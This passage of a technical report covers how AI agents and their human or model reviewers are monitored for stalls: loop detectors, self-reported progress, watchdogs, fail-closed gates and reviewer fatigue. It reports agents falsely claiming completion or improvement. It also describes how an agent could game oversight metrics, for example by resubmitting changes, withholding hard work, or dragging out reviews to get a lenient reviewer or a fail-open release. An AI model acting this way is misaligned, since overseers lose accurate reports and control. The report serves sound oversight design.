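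A less rigid measure is novelty, such as the share of recent results that the agent hadn't seen before. Falling novelty is a bad sign in an agent searching for the cause of a fault, but it may be a good sign in a reviewer, because a healthy review might raise nine objections, then three, then none. A novelty alarm would have caught the AstroReview reviewer that kept making the same comments, but the refund reviewer raises a new objection every round and would never trigger it. For that reviewer, the team could track whether the number of open objections falls, as a decreasing measure does in a proof.

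### Detectors in current agent software

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a "stuck detector" that is on by default and can halt a run. It looks for five patterns:

- the same action with the same result, four or more times
- the same action ending in an error, three or more times
- three or more messages in a row from the agent without user input or meaningful progress
- two action-and-result pairs that alternate for six or more cycles
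- repeated errors from exceeding the amount of text the model can take in

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a detector for another agent program that allows more repeats before acting. It keeps the last 30 tool calls, warns after 10 repeats and blocks after 20 if the results are identical too. For shell commands, it ignores details that vary between harmless repeats, such as how long a command took. This detector is off by default because OpenClaw considers it rarely necessary for the strongest models. A narrower guard, which is on by default, stops a run if the agent makes the same call three times with the same result just after the software has compressed the agent's history.

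Legitimate waiting can trigger both detectors. Suppose an agent starts a test suite that takes 25 minutes and checks on it once a minute, getting the reply "running" each time. If the agent's stated reasoning is also the same each time, OpenHands counts it as stuck after four minutes. OpenClaw's detector, if switched on, blocks the agent after 20 minutes. PraisonAI, another agent framework, advises users to raise the limits or turn off the polling detector for such work. LyalinDotCom reported in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* that even a single slow command can trigger loop detection in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent.

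A stall can look exactly like this waiting. *Bug*, a user report on Google's AI developer forum, describes an agent that kept polling a background command. The command had finished, but the status tool still returned "RUNNING", and the user had to cancel the run by hand. No analysis of the agent's calls could have distinguished this case from the test suite, so a separate check was needed to see whether the command was still running.

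Reworded repeats cause the opposite error, a missed loop. An agent might search the code for "refund zero test", then "zero refund tests", then "test refund of 0", and get the same empty result each time. OpenHands compares the content of each action and the agent's reasoning, so these searches don't match. Even an identical command may not match if the agent words its reasoning differently. CLFutureX, a contributor to OpenHands, also reported that the detector missed loops when the model requested several actions in one reply.

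*Module loop_detector* describes another detector, which looks for five calls to the same tool with different arguments but identical results. This rule would catch the reworded searches, but it would also flag an agent that correctly searches five folders and finds nothing. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* leaves more to developers' judgement. By default, it treats two calls as the same if all their inputs match, but developers can change that definition or exempt tools whose repeated calls are harmless.

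Gemini CLI adds a language model that judges whether the agent is stuck. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, explains that the model had been flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files, as loops. The model received only recent turns, without the user's request, so it had no evidence that the repetition was the task. The fix included the request and instructed the model to compare file names and other arguments. It also delayed the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthened the default interval between checks from three turns to ten, so a real loop may now run longer before the model checks for it.

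None of these designs seems likely to catch the refund livelock, in which every revision is different. The detectors also mostly examine a single agent's run. OpenHands considers only events since the last user message, so its detector starts over every round if each objection reaches the coding agent as a user message.

### Can agents report their own progress?

A team could ask the agent how far it has got instead of counting. Many agent frameworks already use the model's own signals to help decide whether a run continues. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested how accurate such signals are. In one run, the agent had to bring a connection up to at least 200 megabits a second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent declared the task done and the software stopped.

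Their main test used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, which marked it as gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read the resulting state. The state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag before the first action.

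Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks, and four of them rarely gave a tag at all. Among the seven that usually did, accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task:

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

(Strict scoring gave GPT-6 Astra zero throughout because it wrapped its tags in extra formatting. The figures here ignore the wrapper.)

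For the five models that were least accurate when work was partly done, 82–90% of the wrong tags at that stage named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 instead often reported finished work as unfinished. That mistake is safer, but it could also cause a stall if the loop waits for the agent to declare its work complete before reviewing it.

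Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks with each history and correct answer fixed in advance. For six of seven models, reporting was 29 to 89 percentage points less reliable before the end of a task than at the end. In these tasks, the models mainly failed by omitting the report or calling another tool instead. Telling the model the true stage closed little of the gap, and a reminder added at most 9.3 points.

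In one experiment, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to completion. An agent that escalates a change to an engineer could similarly report it as finished before the engineer has opened it.

Relying on the reports hurt performance in full runs too. The completion rate was 13 percentage points lower for agents that had to give a progress marker than for agents whose runs ended when they stopped calling tools. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs that required them, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The two groups also had different instructions, so the marker rule may not explain the whole difference.

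Reports of improvement can be even less informative than reports of stage. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. The agent had no network route to the simulator. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought no gain or a loss. A gate that relied on the agent's claims accepted every edit, and average sign-ups rose from 33 to a peak of 95 before falling to 77.

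Replacing self-assessment with a stronger reviewing model only partly helped. The reviewer saw the complete files, the edits and its own past verdicts, but it still accepted 40% of the edits that didn't help and rejected 38% of those that did. A gate that used the simulator's count instead ended at 113 sign-ups. On another task, where the files showed whether the requirements were met, the same reviewing model made no such errors. This was a pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement, so the percentages could easily change.

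### When the count becomes the target

When a team uses a metric to decide which agents to keep, restart or train further, the metric will tend to improve whether or not the work does. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. For example, when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid its own loops, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success barely moved, from 25.1% to 25.9%. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%, so it had replaced some of the looping with stopping. The same training raised success by about seven points in two larger models, so fewer loops can also reflect real improvement.

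Blocking repeated calls had even less effect on how often the agent tried to make them. The agent proposed a duplicate call in 71.3% of tasks when software refused duplicates and returned the earlier result, compared with 69.8% without the block.

For an oversight loop, it helps to ask who could improve each number without resolving anything useful.

| Measure | How to improve it without real progress | Who could do it alone |
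|---|---|---|
| Reviews an hour | Send or review the same work again | Agent or reviewer |
| Changes resolved | Split one change into ten trivial ones, or approve everything | Agent or reviewer |
| Passes per change | Reject changes instead of returning them | Reviewer |
| Age of the oldest change | Withdraw it and submit it under a new number | Agent, if it assigns the numbers |
| Repeated actions | Reword them, or stop early | Agent |
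| Decisions later found correct | Influence which decisions get checked, or how | Whoever selects or checks them |

The coding agent can't make a submitted change look newer on its own if ordinary software assigns the change a number, keeps the original submission time and links every revision to that original submission. It also can't fake a correct decision if an engineer picks a random sample of decisions and tests them with checks that the agent can't read or edit. The reviewer shouldn't control the sample either.

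Park and Choi similarly required that an independent process produce their count of sign-ups and that the agent be unable to write to it. They also required that nobody could verify the outcome from the agent's transcript alone, which suited their experiment but isn't something an oversight team needs. Even with these protections, relying on the count sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. For example, removing email confirmation raised sign-ups, so the gate accepted the change, while the reviewing model objected that the extra sign-ups would be unverified.

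The agent also controls when it first submits a change. If it holds back difficult work, the backlog shrinks, the oldest change looks newer, and a larger share of submissions gets a quick decision. The team can check for this by comparing the tasks it has assigned to the agent with the changes the reviewer has received.

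## How should a watchdog be built, and what should it do when it fires?

A progress metric helps only if something reacts when it stops moving. Even if the refund team's dashboard prominently showed the age of the oldest change, nobody might look at it until Thursday. A watchdog is a separate mechanism that raises an alarm or takes action when expected evidence of progress doesn't arrive in time. Watchdogs have long been used in the small computers inside machines, and the classic mistakes made there are easy to repeat with AI agents.

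### The hardware watchdog timer

A hardware watchdog is a counter wired to a processor's reset line. It counts down, and the software has to keep restarting the count before it reaches zero, which engineers call "kicking" the watchdog. If the software hangs, the kicks stop, the count reaches zero, and the processor restarts. The software doesn't have to detect its own failure.

In *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, Ganssle compares two spacecraft whose software hung. A watchdog saved Pathfinder, and engineers then sent a fix to Mars. The Clementine team wished they had used their watchdog timer, though they noted that a simple one might not have caught the failure.

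According to *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers* (2010), the biggest mistake is not using a watchdog. The second is kicking it from a timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware runs at fixed intervals whatever the main program is doing. In the article's example, the watchdog fires after 250 milliseconds without a kick, and the interrupt kicks it every 200, so the main program can hang forever without the watchdog firing. According to the article, this is in some ways worse than having no watchdog, because people believe they are protected.

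The refund team would make the same mistake if its watchdog counted any finished review as a kick. The watchdog would then get 40 kicks an hour throughout the stall.

Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* recommends kicking the watchdog from the program's main loop, and allows an interrupt to do so only after checking flags that confirm the various parts of the program ran correctly. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) adds that every task must contribute to the kick, because activity in one task doesn't show that the others are working. In an oversight loop, each open change is like a task, so a decision on change 12 shouldn't reset the timer for change 17.

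An ordinary watchdog reacts only to kicks that come too late. A windowed watchdog also restarts the processor if a kick comes too early. Applied EE's *Watchdogs &amp; Recovery* describes the fault this catches, in which a program races through its main loop and kicks the watchdog on every pass without doing useful work. Review times can have a lower limit too. If the test suite takes six minutes and an approval arrives after ten seconds, the reviewer can't have waited for the results. A lower limit wouldn't expose the refund livelock, though, because those reviews run at a normal pace.

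*Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs* (Lou, Huang and Smith) describes how some hardware watchdogs act in two stages. The first timeout interrupts the processor and the second resets it, so the software has a chance to recover or save evidence before the restart.

### Kafka's two timers

Apache Kafka passes streams of messages between programs. It divides each stream into partitions and gives each partition to one program in a group of "consumers". If that consumer gets stuck, the partition's messages wait until another consumer takes over.

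Apache Kafka's *KIP-62*, an adopted design proposal, explains that consumers used to send heartbeats from the same thread that processed messages. Any stall in processing therefore stopped the heartbeats too, much as the advice on hardware watchdogs recommends. But one timeout had to cover both crashes and slow work, so if a batch could take ten minutes, Kafka also needed ten minutes to detect a crash.

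The proposal split the timeout in two. The first timer tracks heartbeats, which a background thread now sends. According to Apache Kafka's *Consumer Configs*, the thread sends one every three seconds by default, and Kafka removes a consumer after 45 seconds without one. The second timer, `max.poll.interval.ms`, limits how long a consumer may go without calling `poll` to fetch more messages. If a consumer exceeds this limit, which is five minutes by default, it normally leaves the group and another consumer takes over its partitions. Apache Kafka's *Class KafkaConsumer&lt;K,V&gt;* gives "livelock" as the reason for this timer.

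Kafka's developers also considered letting programmers send heartbeats themselves. They rejected the idea because they expected most programmers to start a thread that sent heartbeats in a loop, which is the same mistake as resetting a watchdog from a timer interrupt.

The poll timer can fail in a similar way. For work of unpredictable length, the documentation recommends moving the processing to another thread so that the consumer can keep polling. A poll then shows only that the polling thread is running. Kafka Streams, a library built on Kafka, once set the timer's limit to infinity because the consumer didn't poll during a recovery step that could take any length of time. Apache Kafka's *KIP-442* brought back a finite limit, partly to deal with threads that get stuck.

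A bug report, Apache Kafka's *KafkaConsumer stops fetching*, describes a stall that satisfied both timers for about 50 hours. The consumer sent heartbeats and polled on schedule, but every poll came back empty. Its own metrics showed it had caught up with the stream, while Kafka's servers recorded a growing backlog. It kept saving the same position in the stream. At the usual 40 messages a second, the backlog would have reached about seven million. The team found out from a customer, and only a restart helped. An alarm comparing the saved position with the arrival of new messages would have caught the stall within minutes.

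### Kubernetes probes

Kubernetes sends each program a small request, called a probe, rather than waiting for the program to send a kick. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* explains that failing a liveness probe leads to a restart, while failing a readiness probe only stops new traffic. By default, Kubernetes probes every ten seconds and acts after three failures in a row. Teams often use the same check for both probes but require more failures before a restart, so a struggling program stops getting new traffic before it is restarted. Similarly, if a reviewer fails its checks, new changes could go elsewhere for a while before anyone restarts it.

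A probe tests only what the program's answer depends on. If the refund reviewer always replies "OK", it passes every probe during the stall. Kubernetes also counts a web probe that gets 11 or more redirects as a success with a warning, so a program that redirects forever looks healthy.

### Checkers that imitate the main program

Heartbeats and shallow probes miss many serious failures. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 partial failures, in which part of a program stops working properly while the rest carries on. Twenty came from each of five systems: ZooKeeper, the database Cassandra, the file system HDFS, the Apache web server and the cluster manager Mesos.

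In 48 of the 100 cases, some function was stuck even though the program could still answer heartbeats. In 68, the program couldn't recover without a restart or repair. Diagnosis took a median of six days and five hours. These figures describe partial failures that developers had marked as critical, so they don't show how often software in general gets stuck.

In one ZooKeeper outage, the leader still passed its health check and served reads while every request to change data was stuck. A network fault had blocked the leader from writing out a snapshot of its data, and the writing thread held a lock that those requests needed. Restarting the leader didn't help, because the problem soon came back.

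Lou and colleagues built a tool, OmegaGen, that generates watchdogs from a program's own code:

1. It finds the loops that keep running while the program is in service, and the functions they call.
2. From these it keeps the operations that outside conditions can disrupt, such as writing a file or waiting for a lock. It drops steps like sorting, which ordinary tests can check.
3. It packs the remaining operations into small checkers.
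4. It adds hooks to the main program that supply the checkers with current data. The checkers work on copies and write to separate test files, so they don't damage the real ones.
5. The checkers run alongside the main program. One raises an alarm if it hits an error, takes more than four seconds or becomes much slower than usual.

In the ZooKeeper case, the checker attempted the same kind of write, got stuck too and raised an alarm after 4.3 seconds.

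The researchers reproduced 22 real failures in six systems and compared OmegaGen with four other detectors. The systems' built-in heartbeats couldn't detect failures of this kind.

| Detector | Failures caught (of 22) | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaGen's checkers | 20 | 1.2% of checks |
| Logs and performance metrics | 11 | 9.6% |
| Memory, disk and thread use | 9 | 6.3% |
| Responses that clients receive | 7 | not reported |
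| Synthetic requests | 3 | 0% |

The four other detectors together caught 14. OmegaGen's median detection time was 4.2 seconds. Its checkers reduced throughput by 5.0–6.6% and raised average response times by 9.3–12.2%, a noticeable slowdown for a busy service.

OmegaGen gave no false alarms during 12 hours of moderate load. It did give some under stress, where using a second check to confirm each fault cut the highest false alarm rate to 0.07% of checks. Each checker ran once a second, so at that rate a single checker under constant stress would still give about 60 false alarms a day.

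The detection results may also overstate how well the tool works. Eight of the 20 detections relied on rules written for a particular system, and seven of the 22 failures came from the study that had shaped the general rules. In a separate test, OmegaGen caught 13 of 16 artificial faults.

One of OmegaGen's two misses was a livelock. YARN, which assigns applications to machines, kept trying to assign an application to a machine whose name it couldn't look up, and retried forever. OmegaGen had skipped the faulty function because it mainly built a data structure. The detector that watched clients' responses and the one that watched the logs both caught the problem. A checker that imitated the refund reviewer would probably miss the reviewer's livelock too, because reading the code, calling the model and posting comments all work.

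Some of the same researchers later worked on finding such faults before release. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (Wu, Pan and Huang, 2024) describes Legolas, which injects faults during testing and found 20 new partial-failure bugs in six widely used systems.

### A status protocol for agents

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026), a draft published for discussion, applies the distinction between heartbeats and progress to AI agents. ASP is a common format in which agents report their condition to a status server. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and the server marks it "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals without one. The draft recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop, for the same reason as with hardware.

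ASP also has an optional test for stalls. Each heartbeat carries a counter, `progressSeq`, which the agent increases whenever it completes a step such as a model call, a tool call or a message. When the agent registers, it declares how long the counter may go unchanged. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter doesn't change for that long, the server marks the agent "stalled". Agents can't assign that status to themselves.

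This test would miss the refund livelock, because the agent and the reviewer keep completing steps and their counters keep rising. It also ignores tasks that are waiting for approval, so an approval that never comes doesn't count as a stall. Another optional field, in which an agent declares a task's maximum duration, comes closer to what the team needs. If the task hasn't ended within that time, the server may mark it "timed-out", even if it is waiting for approval.

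Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false states indefinitely, and that no liveness mechanism alone can reveal this. An uncompromised agent with a faulty counter would mislead in the same way. ASP therefore lets supervisors, safety filters and other agents report what they observe. If callers report repeated timeouts, the server shows this next to the agent's claim to be healthy, without replacing it. The paper includes no measurements of how well any of these mechanisms detect stalls.

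### A watchdog for the refund reviewer

The refund team can avoid relying on such reports if ordinary software keeps a decision record with each change's number, first submission, reviews and final decision. A small program could read the record every minute and raise an alarm if:

- a change has passed its deadline without a final decision
- changes are open, but none has had a final decision for 15 minutes
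- a decision came sooner than the tests could have finished
- the record is unreadable or has stopped updating.

Without the last rule, a broken log would look like a loop with nothing to do. The program only compares times, so it doesn't need a language model.

The record contains no new evidence when no work is coming in, so a reviewer that breaks on Friday night may go unnoticed until Monday. Synthetic test items, which are invented changes with known correct outcomes, fill this gap by entering the loop the same way as real changes. Every hour, a script could submit one sound change, which the reviewer should approve, and one with an obvious flaw. Whenever the reviewer returns the flawed change, the script resubmits it unaltered. If the loop allows three returns, the reviewer should reject or escalate the change by the fourth review. The two items would expose a reviewer that approves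 everything, rejects everything or ignores its limit on returns.

The release software has to recognise test items and keep them out of the live code, but the reviewer shouldn't be able to tell them apart from real changes. The team should also exclude test items from its progress metrics. Otherwise, decisions on easy test items could reset the 15-minute alarm while every real change kept circulating without a decision.

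Synthetic requests caught only three of the 22 failures that Lou and colleagues reproduced, and test items can miss failures in the same way. If a share *q* of changes would get stuck, and the test items are a fair sample of real changes, the chance that at least one of *n* items gets stuck is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If one change in ten gets stuck, 22 test items give a 90% chance of exposing the problem. If one in 10,000 does, the team would need about 23,000 items for the same chance. Test items therefore suit faults that affect much of the loop, while catching rare cases requires a deadline on every change.

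The watchdog should have its own account, with permission to read the record, alert an engineer and pause the agent. It shouldn't be able to approve changes, because a fault in the watchdog could then release unreviewed code. The agent and the reviewer should have no access to the account.

The watchdog also needs its own machine, clock and way of reaching the engineer. Applied EE notes that a hardware watchdog with an independent clock still works if the processor's main clock fails. An alert sent through the refund team's stuck queue would get stuck too, like the engineers' commands in the 2015 DynamoDB outage.

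### Choosing a response

A restart is the standard response to a hung processor, but it suits only some of the stalls in an oversight loop.

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert an engineer | The cause is unclear | After many false alarms, nobody reads the next one |
| Restart the reviewer | The process has hung or its memory is corrupted | The stall returns, and the evidence may be gone |
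| Shed load by holding back new changes | The reviewer is overloaded | Revisions of old changes keep the loop busy |
| Change the reviewer | One reviewer keeps finding new objections | The agent may end up with a more lenient reviewer |
| Escalate the change to a named engineer | A few changes are stuck | The engineer becomes the next bottleneck |
| Pause the agent | The agent keeps acting while alerts wait | Useful work stops, perhaps halfway through a task |

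A restart would probably do little for the refund livelock. The code and the review instructions would be the same, and a reviewer with no memory of its earlier objections might raise them again. Holding back new changes wouldn't help either. Escalation would help, but thirty changes at 15 minutes each would take an engineer seven and a half hours.

A replacement reviewer could clear most of them first. It would read each change with the outstanding objections. It could then approve, reject or escalate the change, but not return it. Ordinary software should choose the replacement and hold it to the same safety criteria. Otherwise an agent could get a more lenient reviewer by dragging out the first review.

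The team could copy the two-stage hardware watchdog. When the alarm first goes off, the watchdog saves the record and the reviewer's recent output, alerts the engineer and stops sending new changes to the reviewer. If there is still no decision after 15 minutes, it brings in the replacement. Saving the evidence first is worthwhile because the 100 partial failures took a long time to diagnose. OmegaGen similarly stores the data that each failed check was using.

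If the team does use restarts, it should start with the "micro-reboot" that Lou and colleagues suggest, which restarts only the faulty component and takes milliseconds. For the reviewer, this could mean abandoning one review and starting it again. Whatever the response, the alarm should stay on until real changes get final decisions, because a process that restarts successfully may go back to returning everything.

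### Failing closed or open

Some changes will still be undecided after the watchdog has tried every response, so the loop needs a default. A fail-closed gate keeps them out of the live code, and a fail-open gate lets them in.

The argument for failing closed is that it preserves the safety property. An unreviewed change to the refund code could pay money to the wrong people, and the company might never get it back. Failing open also gives agents and attackers a reason to cause stalls, because anyone who keeps the reviewer busy long enough gets their change released without approval.

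But delay keeps the refund bug in the live code, and delaying a security fix leaves a hole open. The company may also switch off a gate that blocks everything. A cautious rule can even spread a failure, as in the 2015 DynamoDB outage. Kubernetes avoids acting on weak evidence by doing nothing when a probe returns "unknown" and checking again, since a needless restart could take down a healthy program.

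Suppose 2% of undecided changes would each cause $10,000 of damage if released, and each day of delay costs $50 per change. Releasing an undecided change would then cost $200 on average, the same as four days of delay. An engineer could almost certainly decide within four days, so the gate should stay closed. In practice, the share of harmful changes would probably be higher than 2%, because changes that get stuck in review may be worse than average, and it would rise if agents learned that a stall leads to release.

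Failing closed makes the most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and deletions. For an edit to a help page's wording, the gate could reasonably fail open, provided it notifies someone who can reverse the edit. Even a gate that fails closed should reject the action after a set time, so that the agent or an engineer can try something else.

If an automated monitor stalls and the watchdog does nothing, the system fails open, meaning the agent keeps running without working oversight. Failing closed means pausing the agent, much as OpenAI pauses a training run under its rule on unresolved alerts. ASP also has an intermediate status, "sandboxed", for an agent with reduced permissions. A sandboxed coding agent might still be able to read code and run tests but not release anything.

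### When restarts become the stall

A watchdog can itself cause a livelock. Before Kafka split its timers, a batch of messages that always took longer than the timeout could never finish. Kafka would remove the consumer and give the batch to another, which would start over and time out too. *KIP-62* notes that this continued until a user noticed and adjusted the settings. *KAFKA-3280*, an earlier complaint, mentions "very ugly rebalance loops" that can be very hard to diagnose.

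Kubernetes can produce the same pattern. With the default settings, a liveness probe restarts a program that hasn't answered within about 30 seconds. If the program needs a minute to start, the probe keeps restarting it before it finishes. A startup probe prevents this by suspending the other probes until the program is running. The example in the Kubernetes documentation allows five minutes. According to the documentation, restarts under heavy load can also cascade, because the remaining copies take on the extra work.

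Backoff, meaning a longer wait after each attempt, reduces the damage from repeated restarts. A watchdog that restarts a reviewer every ten minutes does so 144 times a day, but only seven times on the first day if it doubles the interval after each restart. Longer intervals can also fix the problem by giving the reviewer enough time to finish. A review that needs 45 minutes fails when the watchdog allows 10, 20 or 40 minutes, but succeeds on the fourth attempt, when it allows 80. If several reviewers fail together, a random delay should be added to each restart so that they don't all restart at once.

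Backoff can't help a reviewer that will never decide, so restarts also need a limit. For example, after three restarts without a decision, the watchdog could stop restarting the reviewer and call the engineer. The restart count, like the review count, has to survive a crash, and only a final decision on a real change should reset it to zero. If a successful start also reset it, the reviewer could restart forever without reaching the limit.

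Restarts that appear to work deserve attention too. Ganssle notes that Clementine had been reset 16 times before its final failure.

### Watching the watchdog

The watchdog can also fail, and so can any second watchdog added to check it. ASP has monitoring agents report their own condition like any other agent. If one becomes unreachable or stalls, a coordinating agent can sandbox the agents that monitor was watching until monitoring resumes, though the coordinating agent can also fail.

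The refund team could test its watchdog by making it fire on purpose. Every Monday morning, a script could add a test change to the record and make sure nobody decides it before its 10:00 deadline. The engineer then expects an alarm at 10:00. If it hasn't arrived by 10:15, a basic timer run by a different company calls her. If both fail, she may still notice that her Monday alarm never came.

Adding more watchdogs soon helps very little. If one watchdog is down 1% of the time, the loop is unprotected for about 88 hours a year. With two independent watchdogs, that falls to about 53 minutes. But if a shared network fault disables both 0.1% of the time, the loop is unprotected for about nine hours a year or more, and a third watchdog on the same network wouldn't change that. Moving one of the two to a separate network would help more.

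The team could also treat silence as a failure, as a hardware watchdog does. The agent's permission to act could expire every 30 minutes unless the watchdog renews it, which it would do only while the decision record shows progress. If the watchdog crashed, the permission would lapse and the agent would stop, even if nobody noticed the crash. The drawback is that a fault in the watchdog halts useful work. Mass renewal can also fail, as it did for AWS's lease manager in 2025, so a team with many agents should test whether the watchdog can restore all their permissions at once.

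## How can working human review be told from review in name only?

Some changes go to a person because the reviewing model escalates them or a watchdog takes them away from it. Suppose the refund team sends its thirty stuck changes to one engineer. She might send each one back with another question, and by Friday have read all thirty twice without deciding any. Or she might approve all thirty in six minutes without reading them, because she has her own work to finish.

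A human reviewer who returns every change looks as busy as one who approves every change on a dashboard that counts changes handled. Returning everything violates the progress property, and a deadline on each change will reveal it. Approving everything satisfies both the progress property and the safety property, just as it would for a reviewing model, but an approval is then no longer evidence that the code is sound. Pressure to clear a stuck queue can lead a reviewer to approve everything, since that is the quickest way to stop an alarm about late decisions.

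| What the team measures | She keeps returning changes | She approves without reading | She reviews properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes opened | Many | Many | Many |
| Final decisions | None | Many | Many |
| Oldest undecided change | Keeps ageing | Minutes old | Within the deadline |
| Planted change with a serious flaw | Returned | Approved | Rejected |
| Planted sound change | Returned | Approved | Approved |

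### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier that year, reports 93%. Neither figure proves that users aren't reviewing the commands, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

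Anthropic tested reviewers' attention by having 1,053 paid professional testers work in a special coding environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automated classifier that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for manual approval blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

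The result favours Anthropic's own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even if people protecting their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half of them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a less discouraging result from people without software backgrounds. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Thirty of them allowed one of the seven, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have welcomed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

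Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which probably helped. Overreach was also common, while Anthropic's testers encountered only one dangerous command in a whole session. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note in their study of airport baggage screening, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, that people are less likely to spot rare targets.

Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. Another group of 35 set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for types of action such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 66.8% of the overreach. (Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.)

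Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, describes a way to measure it. A person judges a case alone before seeing the system's advice, and researchers count how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. The refund team could do the same by having the engineer record her verdict before she sees the reviewing model's.

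The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Rejecting a change usually takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to explain why instead of clicking once. The bias towards accepting a system's output can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

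Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alerts that come too often. A tired person tends to dismiss alerts and approve requests, both of which let the agent carry on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that, in consultation responses, Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Attention can slip within minutes. The Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) reports that airport screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high.

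People may not notice that they have stopped checking properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent on short Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round (27.8%) and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect. The team would therefore learn very little by asking the engineer whether she is sure.

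A visible failure restored attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

A clearer display may not help reviewers much. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but with only 12 participants, this could easily be chance. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it.

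### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent design damages the abilities people need to oversee agents. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiments.

The argument is that an agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than a person can follow, and that person is usually also busy with their own work, so approving becomes routine. Someone who no longer does the underlying work then loses the practice needed to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals also reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next review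 weaker still.

The evidence for these steps varies in strength. The experiments on permission prompts and hidden defects support the claim about inattention. The claim about lost skill is based mostly on evidence from older kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early studies of people writing with AI. The training loop is a plausible risk, but nobody has yet shown it happening.

Dissanayake and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. Participants who often used AI agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects than those who rarely did. Programming skill mattered more, with success rising from 16.7% among beginners to 57.1% among advanced programmers. But this was a single comparison of 36 people who rated their own experience, so it can't show how years of supervising agents would affect them.

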